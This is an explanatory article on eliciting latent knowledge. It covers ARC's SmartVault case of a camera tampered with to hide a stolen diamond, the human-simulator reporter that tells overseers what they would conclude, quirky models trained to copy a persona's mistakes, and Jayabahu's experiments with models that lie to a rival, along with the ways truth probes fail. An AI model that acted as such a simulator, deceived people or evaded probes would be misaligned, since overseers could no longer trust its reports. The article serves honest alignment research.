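# Probing for the truth in models fine-tuned to imitate a mistaken labeler

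## What a student might learn from a mistaken supervisor

Latent knowledge is information that an AI model holds internally, whether or not it appears in the model's output. The subject comes up when developers train a model on answers from people or weaker models, both of which make mistakes. Some of these mistakes are random, but others follow a rule that a capable model can learn along with the rest of the material. Researchers study what then happens to the correct answer inside the model, and whether anyone can extract it.

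Suppose a person labels statements of the form "city A lies farther north than city B" by assuming that the city with colder winters is farther north. This works for Oslo and Cairo but fails for London and Toronto, since Toronto has colder winters even though London lies almost eight degrees farther north. The person is the supervisor, and the model trained on the labels is the student. The student was already trained on a great deal of geography text and could state both latitudes. After training on several thousand of these labels, it marks "London lies farther north than Toronto" as false, as the supervisor would.

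The student's answer doesn't show what it has learned. It may now compare temperatures and ignore latitude. It may still work out the latitudes but give the supervisor's answer anyway. Or training may have changed what it knows about geography, so that it would misplace London in any other conversation too. Only disagreement examples, the questions on which the correct label and the supervisor's label differ, can distinguish a student that learned geography from one that learned to imitate the supervisor. Even on those questions, the output shows only which label the student chose, not how it reached it.

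### Activations, probes and AUROC

To go further, researchers look at the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them and mixes in information from earlier text. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the numbers for "bat" may lose their animal features if "baseball" came before. A last step converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The lists at each layer are the model's activations. They change with every input, whereas the model's weights, which determine how each layer computes, are set during training and then stay fixed.

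In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adjust its weights toward a particular kind of answer. Human raters often supply the labels for fine-tuning, so a supervisor's mistakes can enter at this stage.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to measure it without changing it. The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses the common version, which then applies a logistic function to turn the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

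A toy case with three activations shows the arithmetic (real models have thousands per token at each layer). Let the probe's weights be 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and its bias −0.1. A statement about London produces the activations 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The score is

0.8 × 2.0 + 0.3 × (−1.0) − 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0,

which the logistic function converts to about 0.73, a moderately confident "true". A second statement with activations −0.5, 1.0 and 1.0 scores −0.6, or about 0.35, which leans toward "false". Researchers find the weights and bias by fitting them to examples with known labels, so the choice of labels decides what the probe looks for. They also choose where to read. A probe may take the activations at a single token or, like the simplest one in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), average its scores over all the tokens in a text.

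A good probe score means that information is easy to extract at that layer, not just that it is present. A layer can't add information about the input, so anything a late layer holds about a picture was already in the raw pixels. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error on held-out pictures fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. The network had rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum could use. They also warned that a probe with too many inputs can fit even random labels, so performance on fresh examples is the better measure. A probe might also learn to solve the problem by itself. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason to keep probes linear, but notes that simplicity reduces the risk without removing it.

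There is reason to expect that a linear probe can find truth. Earlier probing studies found that true and false statements separated linearly in the activations, and *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way this could happen. The paper uses a one-layer toy model trained on text in which factual statements tend to appear alongside other factual statements. Telling true from false therefore helps the model predict what comes next, and a linear separation emerges.

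Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 is also informative, because it means the probe ranks the statements almost exactly backward. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can reach 1 and still put every statement above the cutoff for "true".

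### The vault and the camera

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) takes its name from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes a hypothetical AI that runs a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that should follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve.

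Many of the resulting plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. The footage would then look fine even though the diamond was gone. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage correctly unless its computation took the tampering into account somewhere. The developers would like to have this latent knowledge.

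The obvious remedy is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which could use the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see. They hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when the plans become too sophisticated for people to check.

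Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The human simulator avoids this mapping because it needs only a model of how people draw conclusions.

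The two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they do equally well in training. Which one training produces therefore depends on the learning procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on one solution among several that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues could not show that this tendency favors the translator, and most of their report is a search for ways to make it do so.

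A human simulator and a direct translator fit error-free labels equally well, but mistakes in the labels favor the simulator. Suppose that in ten of 1,000 labeled videos, a fake diamond fooled the person who supplied the label. A perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches 990 and is penalized for its correct answers on the other ten. Training lowers the penalty, so it pushes toward the simulator. The report's appendix on data errors says that avoiding this would in some sense require no systematic error at all. It adds that some error might be tolerable if the learning procedure already leaned toward honesty. For example, if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm.

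Christiano and colleagues nevertheless set the issue aside for most of the report. They thought flawed data was the easier problem to solve and listed several remedies, such as penalizing only answers that a person is confident are wrong, or training an AI critic to point out where a label might be mistaken. Those remedies suit a supervisor who errs rarely and can be made to hesitate, unlike the one who ranks cities by winter weather, who errs often and feels sure each time.

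They also gave informal criteria for "knowledge" instead of a formal definition. One criterion, which bears directly on probes, is that some feature of the model's computation should track the fact in question, and that this tracking should be part of the reason the model performs well. A probe can test whether a feature tracks the fact, but a probe score alone cannot show whether the tracking helps the model perform well, because that depends on how the model uses the feature.

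The two terms remain in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the distinction. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling the model how good each one is, so that developers can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve.

### A formal version

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes stand for facts about the world, an agent's decisions and the rewards it receives, and whose arrows show what influences what. A fact is latent for the developers if they cannot observe it, in which case their feedback cannot depend on it directly. ELK is then the problem of specifying a training strategy that produces an agent that can answer questions about the facts in the diagram, performs optimally even when conditions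 change, and is honest.

Here, an answer is honest if the agent considers it the most probable one, and truthful if it is correct. A soccer referee who relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false.

Friedl and colleagues generalize the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would endorse. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally on the training objective is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator.

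The earlier claim that any human mistake favors the simulator holds only for learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if the student's best guess about the supervisor's label differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose a supervisor knows the latitudes but mislabels one pair of cities in ten at random. The correct answer is still the best guess at every label, so a student maximizes its expected score by answering correctly. The supervisor who goes by winter weather makes predictable mistakes, and the student does best by copying them.

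Both results concern what an agent says. In the formal setting, the evaluation simulator still has an accurate picture of the world even when it answers wrongly. This follows from an earlier theorem used in the proof, which shows that an agent that comes close enough to optimal behavior under every change of conditions must have learned how its environment works. Fine-tuning on a few thousand labels imposes a far weaker condition. A student could match the weather-minded supervisor perfectly using temperatures alone, and nothing in the training would require it to keep computing latitudes. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks still represent the truth anyway.

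In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) treat elicitation as a search for patterns in a network's activations that track the truth even when its output does not. For this search they built "quirky" models, which make systematic mistakes only for one named persona. Such a test needs a model that can give the right answer, a supervisor whose mistakes the experimenters know in advance, and plenty of examples where the supervisor is wrong, because on all other questions a probe that reads the truth and a probe that reads the supervisor's opinion would agree. The experimenters can then test whether the truth can still be found inside a model trained to output something else.

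## How quirky models are built

Mallen and colleagues build a quirky model by fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained language model on yes-or-no questions that each mention one of two personas, Alice or Bob. The training label is the correct answer if the prompt mentions Alice and follows a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. After fine-tuning, the model should answer correctly for Alice and repeat Bob's mistakes for Bob.

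The team built twelve datasets. Five cover arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring and modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Four cover facts: country capitals, city hemispheres, city populations and book authors. The other three cover science questions (SciQ), sentiment (whether a text is positive) and natural language inference, or NLI (whether one sentence follows from another). Each question has a correct label, Bob's label and a difficulty score.

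### Bob's rules

In the addition dataset, Bob raises the first digit of every sum by one. The correct answer to 25 + 37 is 62, so Bob expects 72. More generally, if the correct sum *s* has *n* digits, Bob expects *s* + 10^(*n*−1). A leading 9 becomes 10, so Bob believes that 8,996 + 13 is 10,009. The model doesn't have to produce a sum itself. It judges one that the prompt proposes, which gives three possible cases:

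| Proposed answer to 25 + 37 | Correct label | Bob's label |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | true | false |
| 72 | false | true |
| 65 | false | false |

The first two cases are disagreement examples. In the third, Alice and Bob both reject the sum, so the model can't get Bob's answers right by always reversing Alice's.

The released addition prompts vary in wording. Bob may be the name at the top of an exam, a grader, or a pupil whom a teacher addresses, and some prompts spell out the numbers. Others negate the equation. For example, if a prompt says that 30 + 14 = 54 "ain't" and the model must finish the sentence with "right" or "wrong", answering "wrong" accepts the sum. This helps distinguish a pattern in the activations that tracks the truth from one that only tracks a particular answer word.

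The questions in the hemisphere dataset are about whether a city lies in the Northern Hemisphere, and Bob consistently answers by longitude instead of latitude. Mallen and colleagues write that Bob counts eastern cities as northern, but in the released collection, *Quirky Models and Datasets*, he counts western cities as northern. For example, he answers yes for Leiria in Portugal and no for Taichung in Taiwan. Each question appears twice, once for each persona. The two labels agree for 34 of the first 50 cities. Of the 16 cities where they differ, 15 are northern cities that Bob places in the south.

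For the population dataset, the question is whether a city has more than 30,000 residents. Bob's labels in *Quirky Models and Datasets* seem to depend on the country, with yes for places in the United States, China and India and no for places in Portugal, Denmark and Yemen. Bob therefore answers yes for Enola, a Pennsylvania town of about 6,000 people, and no for Sanaa, which has two million. The science and language datasets also include both correct labels and labels that Bob produces with a faulty shortcut.

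Mallen and colleagues chose plausible mistakes over the simpler options of inverting every correct label or assigning Bob's labels at random. Inverted labels would contain the same information as the truth. Finding the truth inside a model trained on them would be no surprise, because the model could hardly get them right without first working out the correct answer, and flipping the sign of a probe for Bob's answer would turn it into a probe for the truth. Random labels would leave the model no rule to imitate. A systematic mistake gives it a rule to learn that is distinct from the truth, and a fallible supervisor's mistakes are learnable for the same reason.

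The addition rule only partly avoids the problem with inverted labels. The obvious way to get Bob's answer of 72 is to compute 62 and add ten, so a model that imitates Bob probably computes the correct sum along the way. The hemisphere rule requires only a longitude, so a model could follow it without considering latitude. Finding the correct answer with a probe while the model answers as Bob is therefore more informative for the hemisphere rule than for the addition rule.

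### Easy and hard questions

The experimenters use difficulty scores to imitate a second feature of the problem, that people can check some answers but not others. For addition, the score is the number of digits in the smaller of the two numbers, so 58 + 5 scores 1 and 14,946 + 29,786 scores 5. For population, the score is the negative logarithm of the city's population, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, a post by the research group behind the quirky models. Taichung, with 2.6 million people, scores −6.4, and Leiria, with 45,000, scores −4.7, which makes Leiria the harder case. The hemisphere dataset uses the same scores, presumably because a model is more likely to have read about a large city.

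Mallen and colleagues treat the lowest-scoring quarter of questions as easy and the highest-scoring quarter as hard. Alice's easy questions stand for situations where people can check the answer, such as a vault run by an AI too weak to hide its tampering. Bob's hard questions stand for situations where people can't check the answer and the model may repeat the mistake they would make.

A researcher can train a probe on Alice's easy questions and test it on Bob's hard ones. To pass, the probe has to work for both a different persona and harder questions. If it fails, the researcher can look for the cause by testing it on Bob's easy questions, which change only the persona, and on Alice's hard questions, which change only the difficulty.

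The experimenters need correct labels for all of these questions, including the ones that stand for cases nobody can check. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a probe had found the truth on Bob's hard questions. "Hard" is therefore relative here, since they can check any addition question with a calculator and any hemisphere question with an atlas.

The model also sees correct labels that a real supervisor could not supply. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, rebuilt the quirky models and fine-tuned them on the full training set, including the hard questions. They limited some of their detectors, but not the models, to easy questions. Each model therefore received correct answers, under Alice's name, to the hard questions that humans are supposed to be unable to check. These answers give the model an incentive to keep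 the truth readily available, which it would lack if its only supervisor were fallible.

In two of the datasets, the difficulty scores unintentionally track the correct answers. A population of 30,000 corresponds to a score of about −4.48, so the correct answer is yes for every city that scores lower and no for every city that scores higher. Johnston and colleagues found that all of Alice's easy population questions had the answer yes and none of the hard ones did. In SciQ, more than 99% of the correct labels were "true" among the easy questions, and more than 99% were "false" among the hard ones. If a method trained on the easy questions fails on the hard ones, the cause could be the difficulty or the reversal in the answers.

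Some of the scores also appear to reflect gaps in the data. Plungė in Lithuania and Siaya in Kenya both score 0, the value for a city of one inhabitant, and Andoas in Peru scores −1, the value for a city of ten. The source presumably had no usable population figures for these places. The released labels still list them as having fewer than 30,000 people, and their scores place them among the hardest cities in the dataset.

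### Fine-tuning and the order of learning

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models on each of the twelve datasets, producing 96 quirky models. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A layer that would multiply its input by a matrix *W* multiplies it by *W* + *BA* instead, where *BA* is the correction. Mallen and colleagues used a correction of rank 8, meaning that *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together contain 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

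A rank of 8 also lets the correction move the layer's output in at most eight independent directions. Fine-tuning this way takes little compute, but it may make the model more likely to change only its answer when Bob appears and keep most of its earlier knowledge. Longer training that adjusts every weight could alter that knowledge more deeply, so the LoRA results don't establish what would happen in that case.

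The amount of training data differs widely between datasets. The *Dataset Card for "quirky_addition"* lists 392,000 training examples, since a computer can generate sums without limit. The *Dataset Card for "quirky_hemisphere"* lists only 7,493.

Johnston and colleagues rebuilt the models to study mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for signs in a model's internal computation that it is answering in an unusual way. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1 as base models. In the original datasets, a detector could succeed by checking whether "Alice" appeared in the prompt. They replaced Alice with 16 names for which the model should answer correctly and Bob with 16 names for which it should make mistakes, so the models had to learn which persona each name belonged to. The names in the test questions differed from those in the examples of normal behavior used to train the detectors.

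During this training, the models often learned the correct answers first. Training minimizes the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the label. Early on, the loss fell faster on Alice's questions than on Bob's. It still fell on Bob's because a model that answers everything correctly matches many of his labels. The models began to answer differently for Bob later, and the loss then fell on both sets.

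This order suggests that the models already had much of the relevant knowledge, or acquired it easily, and then learned Bob's deviations as an exception. It doesn't show whether a trained model still computes the correct answer for every prompt and overrides it for Bob, or has learned to skip that computation whenever Bob's name appears.

The order also explains how fine-tuning can fail to produce a quirk. Johnston and colleagues decided when to stop training by tracking the loss on a separate validation set, which starts to rise when a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning rules that apply to new ones. If the loss rises before the model has learned Bob's exception, the version with the lowest loss answers Bob's questions much as it answers Alice's. The amount of training needed varied between datasets. In its first update on the rebuild, EleutherAI reported allowing at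 most 15 passes through the data for addition and hemisphere, 60 for sentiment and NLI, and 120 for capitals.

### Where the quirk did not take

Researchers can check whether a model has become quirky by grading its answers against the truth, once with Alice in the prompt and once with Bob. If the quirk has been learned, the score is high with Alice and much lower with Bob. Two of the original datasets produced little or no gap. On the capitals dataset, the AUROC was 0.93 with Alice and 0.89 with Bob. On the authors dataset, it was 0.64 with either name, which suggests that the models had learned neither Bob's rule nor much about who wrote which book. These datasets are of little use for testing whether a probe finds the truth when the output is wrong, because the output was hardly more wrong with Bob than with Alice.

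The rebuild had the same problem. EleutherAI dropped the capitals and authors datasets after the models began to overfit before they had learned to treat the Bob-like names very differently. Johnston and colleagues later listed modular addition and authors as the datasets that failed on Mistral, and SciQ, hemisphere and authors as those that failed on Llama, but elsewhere in the same paper they name NLI, SciQ and hemisphere as the datasets on which Llama did not learn to distinguish the personas.

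EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* supports the list that includes NLI, since it reports a negative quirkiness coefficient for Llama on SciQ, NLI and hemisphere. The model should have a lower loss on the correct labels than on Bob's when Alice is in the prompt, and the reverse when Bob is. The coefficient is the smaller of these two margins, so a negative value means that the model fails to follow at least one persona.

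Suppose that on a disagreement example with Alice in the prompt, a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and Bob's label 0.1. The losses, which are the negative logarithms of these probabilities, are 0.11 and 2.30, so the margin for Alice is 2.20. With Bob in the prompt, the model gives the correct label 0.6 and Bob's label 0.4. The losses are 0.51 and 0.92, so the margin for Bob is −0.41. Bob's label has become more likely but is still less likely than the correct one, and the model's coefficient is −0.41. Johnston and colleagues average the two margins instead, which would give this model a score of about 0.90, so a positive average doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to give Bob's answers.

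EleutherAI found that Llama was generally less confident than Mistral and that its answers for Bob leaned further toward the correct label. Together, these differences seem to explain Llama's weak quirks on the non-arithmetic datasets. Llama also had a lower loss than Mistral on most datasets, so this doesn't look like a general failure to learn. More training probably wouldn't have helped, since EleutherAI had already chosen the version of each model with the lowest validation loss. A model with better knowledge may be harder to train to give false answers, but comparing two models from different developers can't establish this.

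Because of these failures, the quirky models are useful only where a model has learned both the correct answer and Bob's answer. Such cases are more common in arithmetic, where the rule is precise and examples are plentiful. An average over all twelve datasets mixes them with cases in which the model gave almost no false output, which barely test whether a probe can find the truth when the output is false.

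### What Bob lacks

Bob's mistakes come from a rule attached to a name. The prompt doesn't describe what Bob has seen, how he reasons or what he would fail to notice. To predict his answer about Taichung, a model needs to know only that Taichung lies in the east. The people in the vault example, which ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* revisits, are wrong because they see only the footage, so a model predicting their conclusion needs to represent what the cameras show and what a person would infer from it.

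A model that imitates Bob is therefore a very simple kind of human simulator. If it stores Bob's answer separately from the truth, it can hold the output of two rules, one of which is correct, but it doesn't necessarily represent another person's beliefs. To show that it does, an experiment would need a labeler whose answers change with the evidence, so that the same person would be right about the diamond after walking into the vault and wrong after watching the doctored footage.

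Bob's errors also have little to do with difficulty. A human supervisor would usually be right about simple questions and wrong about complicated ones, but Bob accepts 33 as the sum of 3 and 20. The experimenters separate easy questions from hard ones, but that division plays no part in why Bob is wrong. Johnston and colleagues call the datasets' manipulations "quite artificial" and warn that real tasks will differ from them systematically.

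The persona cue may be the largest departure from ordinary training. A quirky model is trained on the same kinds of questions with two sets of labels, and the prompt indicates which set applies. This rewards the model for keeping the correct answer and Bob's answer apart. A model with a single fallible supervisor gets one set of labels, with correct answers and mistakes both attributed to that supervisor.

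## Ways a model could store two answers at once

A quirky model has to give the correct answer for Alice and the mistaken one for Bob, but this doesn't show which answers it holds internally at any moment. Mallen and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses before running their experiments. In all three, they treat a language model as a collection of simulated personas, because a model that learns to predict text by many writers has to imitate what each would write.

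### Three hypotheses

Under context-dependent knowledge, the model represents a persona's answer only when that persona is in the prompt. The model could have one shared pattern for whether the persona in the prompt would call a statement true, which follows the truth with Alice and Bob's rule with Bob. Or it could have a separate pattern for each persona, with Alice's pattern inactive whenever Bob is in the prompt. In either case, a researcher trying to elicit latent knowledge couldn't read the correct answer directly while the model answers as Bob.

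Under context-independent knowledge, the model represents both personas' answers for every prompt, and the persona cue only determines which one it outputs. A probe could then read Alice's answer while the model gives Bob's.

Under the "Chameleon" hypothesis, the model keeps one central representation in every context and adjusts its output to fit the persona. The central representation might be of the truth, or of what some typical persona believes. Mallen and colleagues thought a central representation could arise because a small set of personas accounts for much of the knowledge in pretraining text. Probing for a persona's beliefs would help a researcher only if that persona tends to be right, because the probe will also find any popular misconception the persona shares.

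Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on Alice's prompts and then tests it on disagreement examples with Bob in the prompt. The hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | What the activations hold with Bob in the prompt | AUROC of the probe against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent, shared pattern | Bob's answer, where the probe looks for Alice's | near 0 |
| Context-dependent, separate patterns | Bob's answer, where the probe doesn't look | near 0.5 |
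| Context-independent | both answers | near 1, if the probe reads the truth |
| Chameleon | a central answer and an adjustment toward Bob's | near 1, if the central answer is the truth and the probe reads it |

This test can't separate the last two hypotheses. To do that, a researcher would have to look for Bob's answer while Alice is in the prompt. Only the hypothesis of context-independent knowledge predicts that Bob's answer is present in that case.

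Mallen and colleagues note that their list leaves out messier arrangements, such as a model that stores the same answer in several places or mixes the strategies. Bob's addition rule also makes the strategies harder to tell apart, since a model may briefly hold the correct sum without storing what Alice would say.

### A toy model of the probe's choice

The table's condition "if the probe reads the truth" matters because training on Alice's prompts doesn't ensure it. A small model shows why. Let *t* be the truth, *b* Bob's answer and *c* the persona, each either +1 or −1. For a proposed sum, *t* = +1 if it is correct and *b* = +1 if Bob would accept it, while *c* = +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. The model's output is

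*o* = (*t* + *b*)/2 + *c*(*t* − *b*)/2.

With Alice in the prompt, the *b* terms cancel and *o* = *t*. With Bob, the *t* terms cancel and *o* = *b*.

Suppose the activations contain both *t* and *o*. By the last layer they have to contain *o*, since the model is about to output it. A probe's score could then be any mix of the two:

*s* = *a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)·*o*,

where *a* is the share of the score that comes from the truth. On Alice's prompts *o* equals *t*, so *s* = *t* for every value of *a*. Every mix fits the training examples perfectly, and it fits fresh examples from Alice just as well. Mallen and colleagues describe this as an underspecification: the same training could be a search for the correct answer or for what the model will output.

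With Bob in the prompt, the score becomes *a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)·*b*. When Bob happens to be right, *b* = *t* and the score is still *t*. On a disagreement example *b* = −*t*, so

*s* = *a*·*t* − (1 − *a*)·*t* = (2*a* − 1)·*t*.

For example, the claim that 25 + 37 = 72 has *t* = −1 and *b* = +1. A probe with *a* = 0.6 scores it −0.2 and correctly classifies it as false. A probe with *a* = 0.4 scores it +0.2 and classifies it as true, matching Bob's label. The same happens on every disagreement example, so the probe classifies all of them correctly when *a* is above one half and none of them correctly when it is below. Its AUROC on these examples jumps from 0 to 1 as *a* crosses that point, although its performance on Alice's prompts doesn't change.

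Questions on which Alice and Bob agree can't distinguish a probe for the truth from a probe for Bob's answer. A probe that always gives Bob's answer would be correct on 34 of the first 50 hemisphere cities, or 68%, and could be mistaken for a mediocre truth probe. On the other 16, where Alice and Bob disagree, it would always be wrong. Mallen and colleagues therefore measured transfer between the personas only on examples where the two disagree.

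The labels don't favor any value of *a*, but the training method still settles on one. Suppose the truth appears in the activations with strength *p* along one direction, and the output with strength *q* along a perpendicular one. A difference-in-means probe, one of the seven methods that Mallen and colleagues tested, takes its weights from the gap between the average activations for true and false statements. On Alice's prompts, that gap is proportional to (*p*, *q*). Applying these weights to the activations (*p*·*t*, *q*·*o*) gives *p*²·*t* + *q*²·*o*, and therefore

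*a* = *p*²/(*p*² + *q*²).

The probe is right about Bob's disagreement examples if the truth is twice as strong as the output (*a* = 0.8), and wrong about them if the output is twice as strong as the truth (*a* = 0.2). So the same method can find the truth at one layer and the model's output at another. In a real network, noise and other features would make the result less all-or-nothing.

In the toy model, the Chameleon hypothesis also doesn't guarantee that a probe can recover the truth at every layer. The output is *t* plus an adjustment, (1 − *c*)(*b* − *t*)/2, which is zero for Alice and −2*t* for Bob when he is wrong. If the model adds this adjustment along the direction that carries *t*, the total along that direction becomes −*t*, which overwrites the correct answer. A probe can recover the truth only if it reads an earlier layer or if the adjustment lies in a different direction.

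### Two perfect probes that disagree

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested this ambiguity in a game where a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. The prescribed answer to a rival is always false, so every rival trial is a disagreement example. On every ally trial, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical labels, a problem Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing".

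One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards, lied to the rival every time. At its final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The probe ranked those trials almost perfectly by the prescribed answer, with an AUROC of 0.994 against that label. The two AUROCs add up to one because the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true one on every rival trial. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low AUROC doesn't show that the model had lost or hidden the truth.

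A second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, which followed instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu compared a probe fitted on ally trials under one system prompt with a probe fitted under a different prompt. Both perfectly classified held-out ally trials under the first prompt, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986. The two probes correspond to the two kinds in the toy model, and no test on ally trials could have distinguished them.

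The mixed probe's success is limited evidence because the probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In that version, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, though no model in that version deceived rivals reliably. The method also needs correct labels for the rival trials, and a supervisor who can't check Bob's hard questions doesn't have equivalent labels for them.

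### The exclusive-or problem

Like the model's output, an exclusive-or (XOR) feature can match the truth on Alice's prompts. The XOR of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. If the features take the values +1 and −1, their XOR is their product with the sign flipped. When *t* is the truth and *c* is +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob, the product *c*·*t* equals the truth on Alice's prompts and its opposite on Bob's. If the activations contain this product, a probe trained on Alice's prompts may pick up some of it as well.

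A weighted sum of two features can't produce their exclusive-or. Applying a cutoff to the sum classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly, or 75%. A network has to compute the exclusive-or separately and give it its own direction. There seems to be no reason to do this for arbitrary pairs of features, but Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, found that language models often do, after setting out to show the opposite.

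Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" and ran them through Llama 2 13B without any fine-tuning. A linear probe could detect with near-perfect accuracy whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. The model has no obvious use for this combination. Other pairs of features gave similar results.

If *t* and *c*·*t* were equally strong, *a* would be one half, and a probe trained with Alice would do no better than chance with Bob. Transfer is even less certain because any other feature that stays constant in the training data, such as the topic or the prompt format, could combine with the truth as the name does and reverse the probe when it changes. A researcher could prevent this only by varying every feature the model represents, which isn't practical.

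Yet probes often transfer. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" ones, though one trained on plain statements worked much less well on negated ones. Probes probably transfer because basic features are usually stronger than their exclusive-ors. Marks found the name and the negation among the three directions along which the activations varied most, but their exclusive-or became visible only from the sixth direction onward.

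Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, offers a reason for this based on a small network trained to compute the logical "and" of every pair among 100 inputs. Both a basic feature and an exclusive-or could be read from the network's neurons, but reading the exclusive-or required larger weights. In one worked example, its weights were as large as 13.3, compared with 4 for the basic feature. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, so it would tend to favor the basic feature when both fit the data. Newgas notes that some forms of the penalty can reverse this preference.

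It is unclear why exclusive-ors appear at all. When Marks shuffled Llama's weights, probes could still read the names and negations, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or of the two no longer beat the 75% baseline, so the exclusive-or seems to depend on something the model learned. One reader suggested that a model computes each feature slightly differently when another is present, which would create a difference that a probe could use. Another reader tried a similar test with review sentiment on an unreleased model and got at most 75% accuracy, so the effect may not be universal.

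Storing both answers may also require little dedicated machinery. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input from a wide enough network with random weights. In their simulation with two underlying variables, about 100 neurons were enough. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't establish that a feature is a prominent part of how a network organizes its activations. They propose three further tests, including transfer to new conditions, but stress that passing them doesn't prove the feature is prominent.

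There is more reason to expect quirky models than Llama 2 to combine the persona with the answers. Multiplying out the formula for *o* gives the products *c*·*t* and *c*·*b*, and no weighted sum of *t*, *b* and *c* with a cutoff can reproduce it, so the network must compute some nonlinear combination of them. A researcher can still tell from a probe's errors whether it relies on *o* or *c*·*t*. With Bob, a probe that relies on *o* fails only on disagreement examples, while one that relies on *c*·*t* also fails on the questions that Bob gets right.

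### When the context changes the direction of truth

Negation is a natural case of the same problem, where *c* is whether a sentence contains "not". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was near 0, so the probes got true and false negations backwards. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that doesn't reverse explained 10%. If the two directions are roughly perpendicular, *a* is about 0.2 and the toy model predicts the reversal. By layer 12 the two directions explained about equal shares, and in the middle layers the one that doesn't reverse became dominant and the probes transferred well.

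Jayabahu's game showed the opposite pattern. Ally-fitted probes read the true bit correctly at earlier layers, but their readings reversed at later layers as the model prepared its answer. A probe can thus track a statement's wording instead of its truth at early layers, or the model's output at late ones, so the choice of layer is part of the test.

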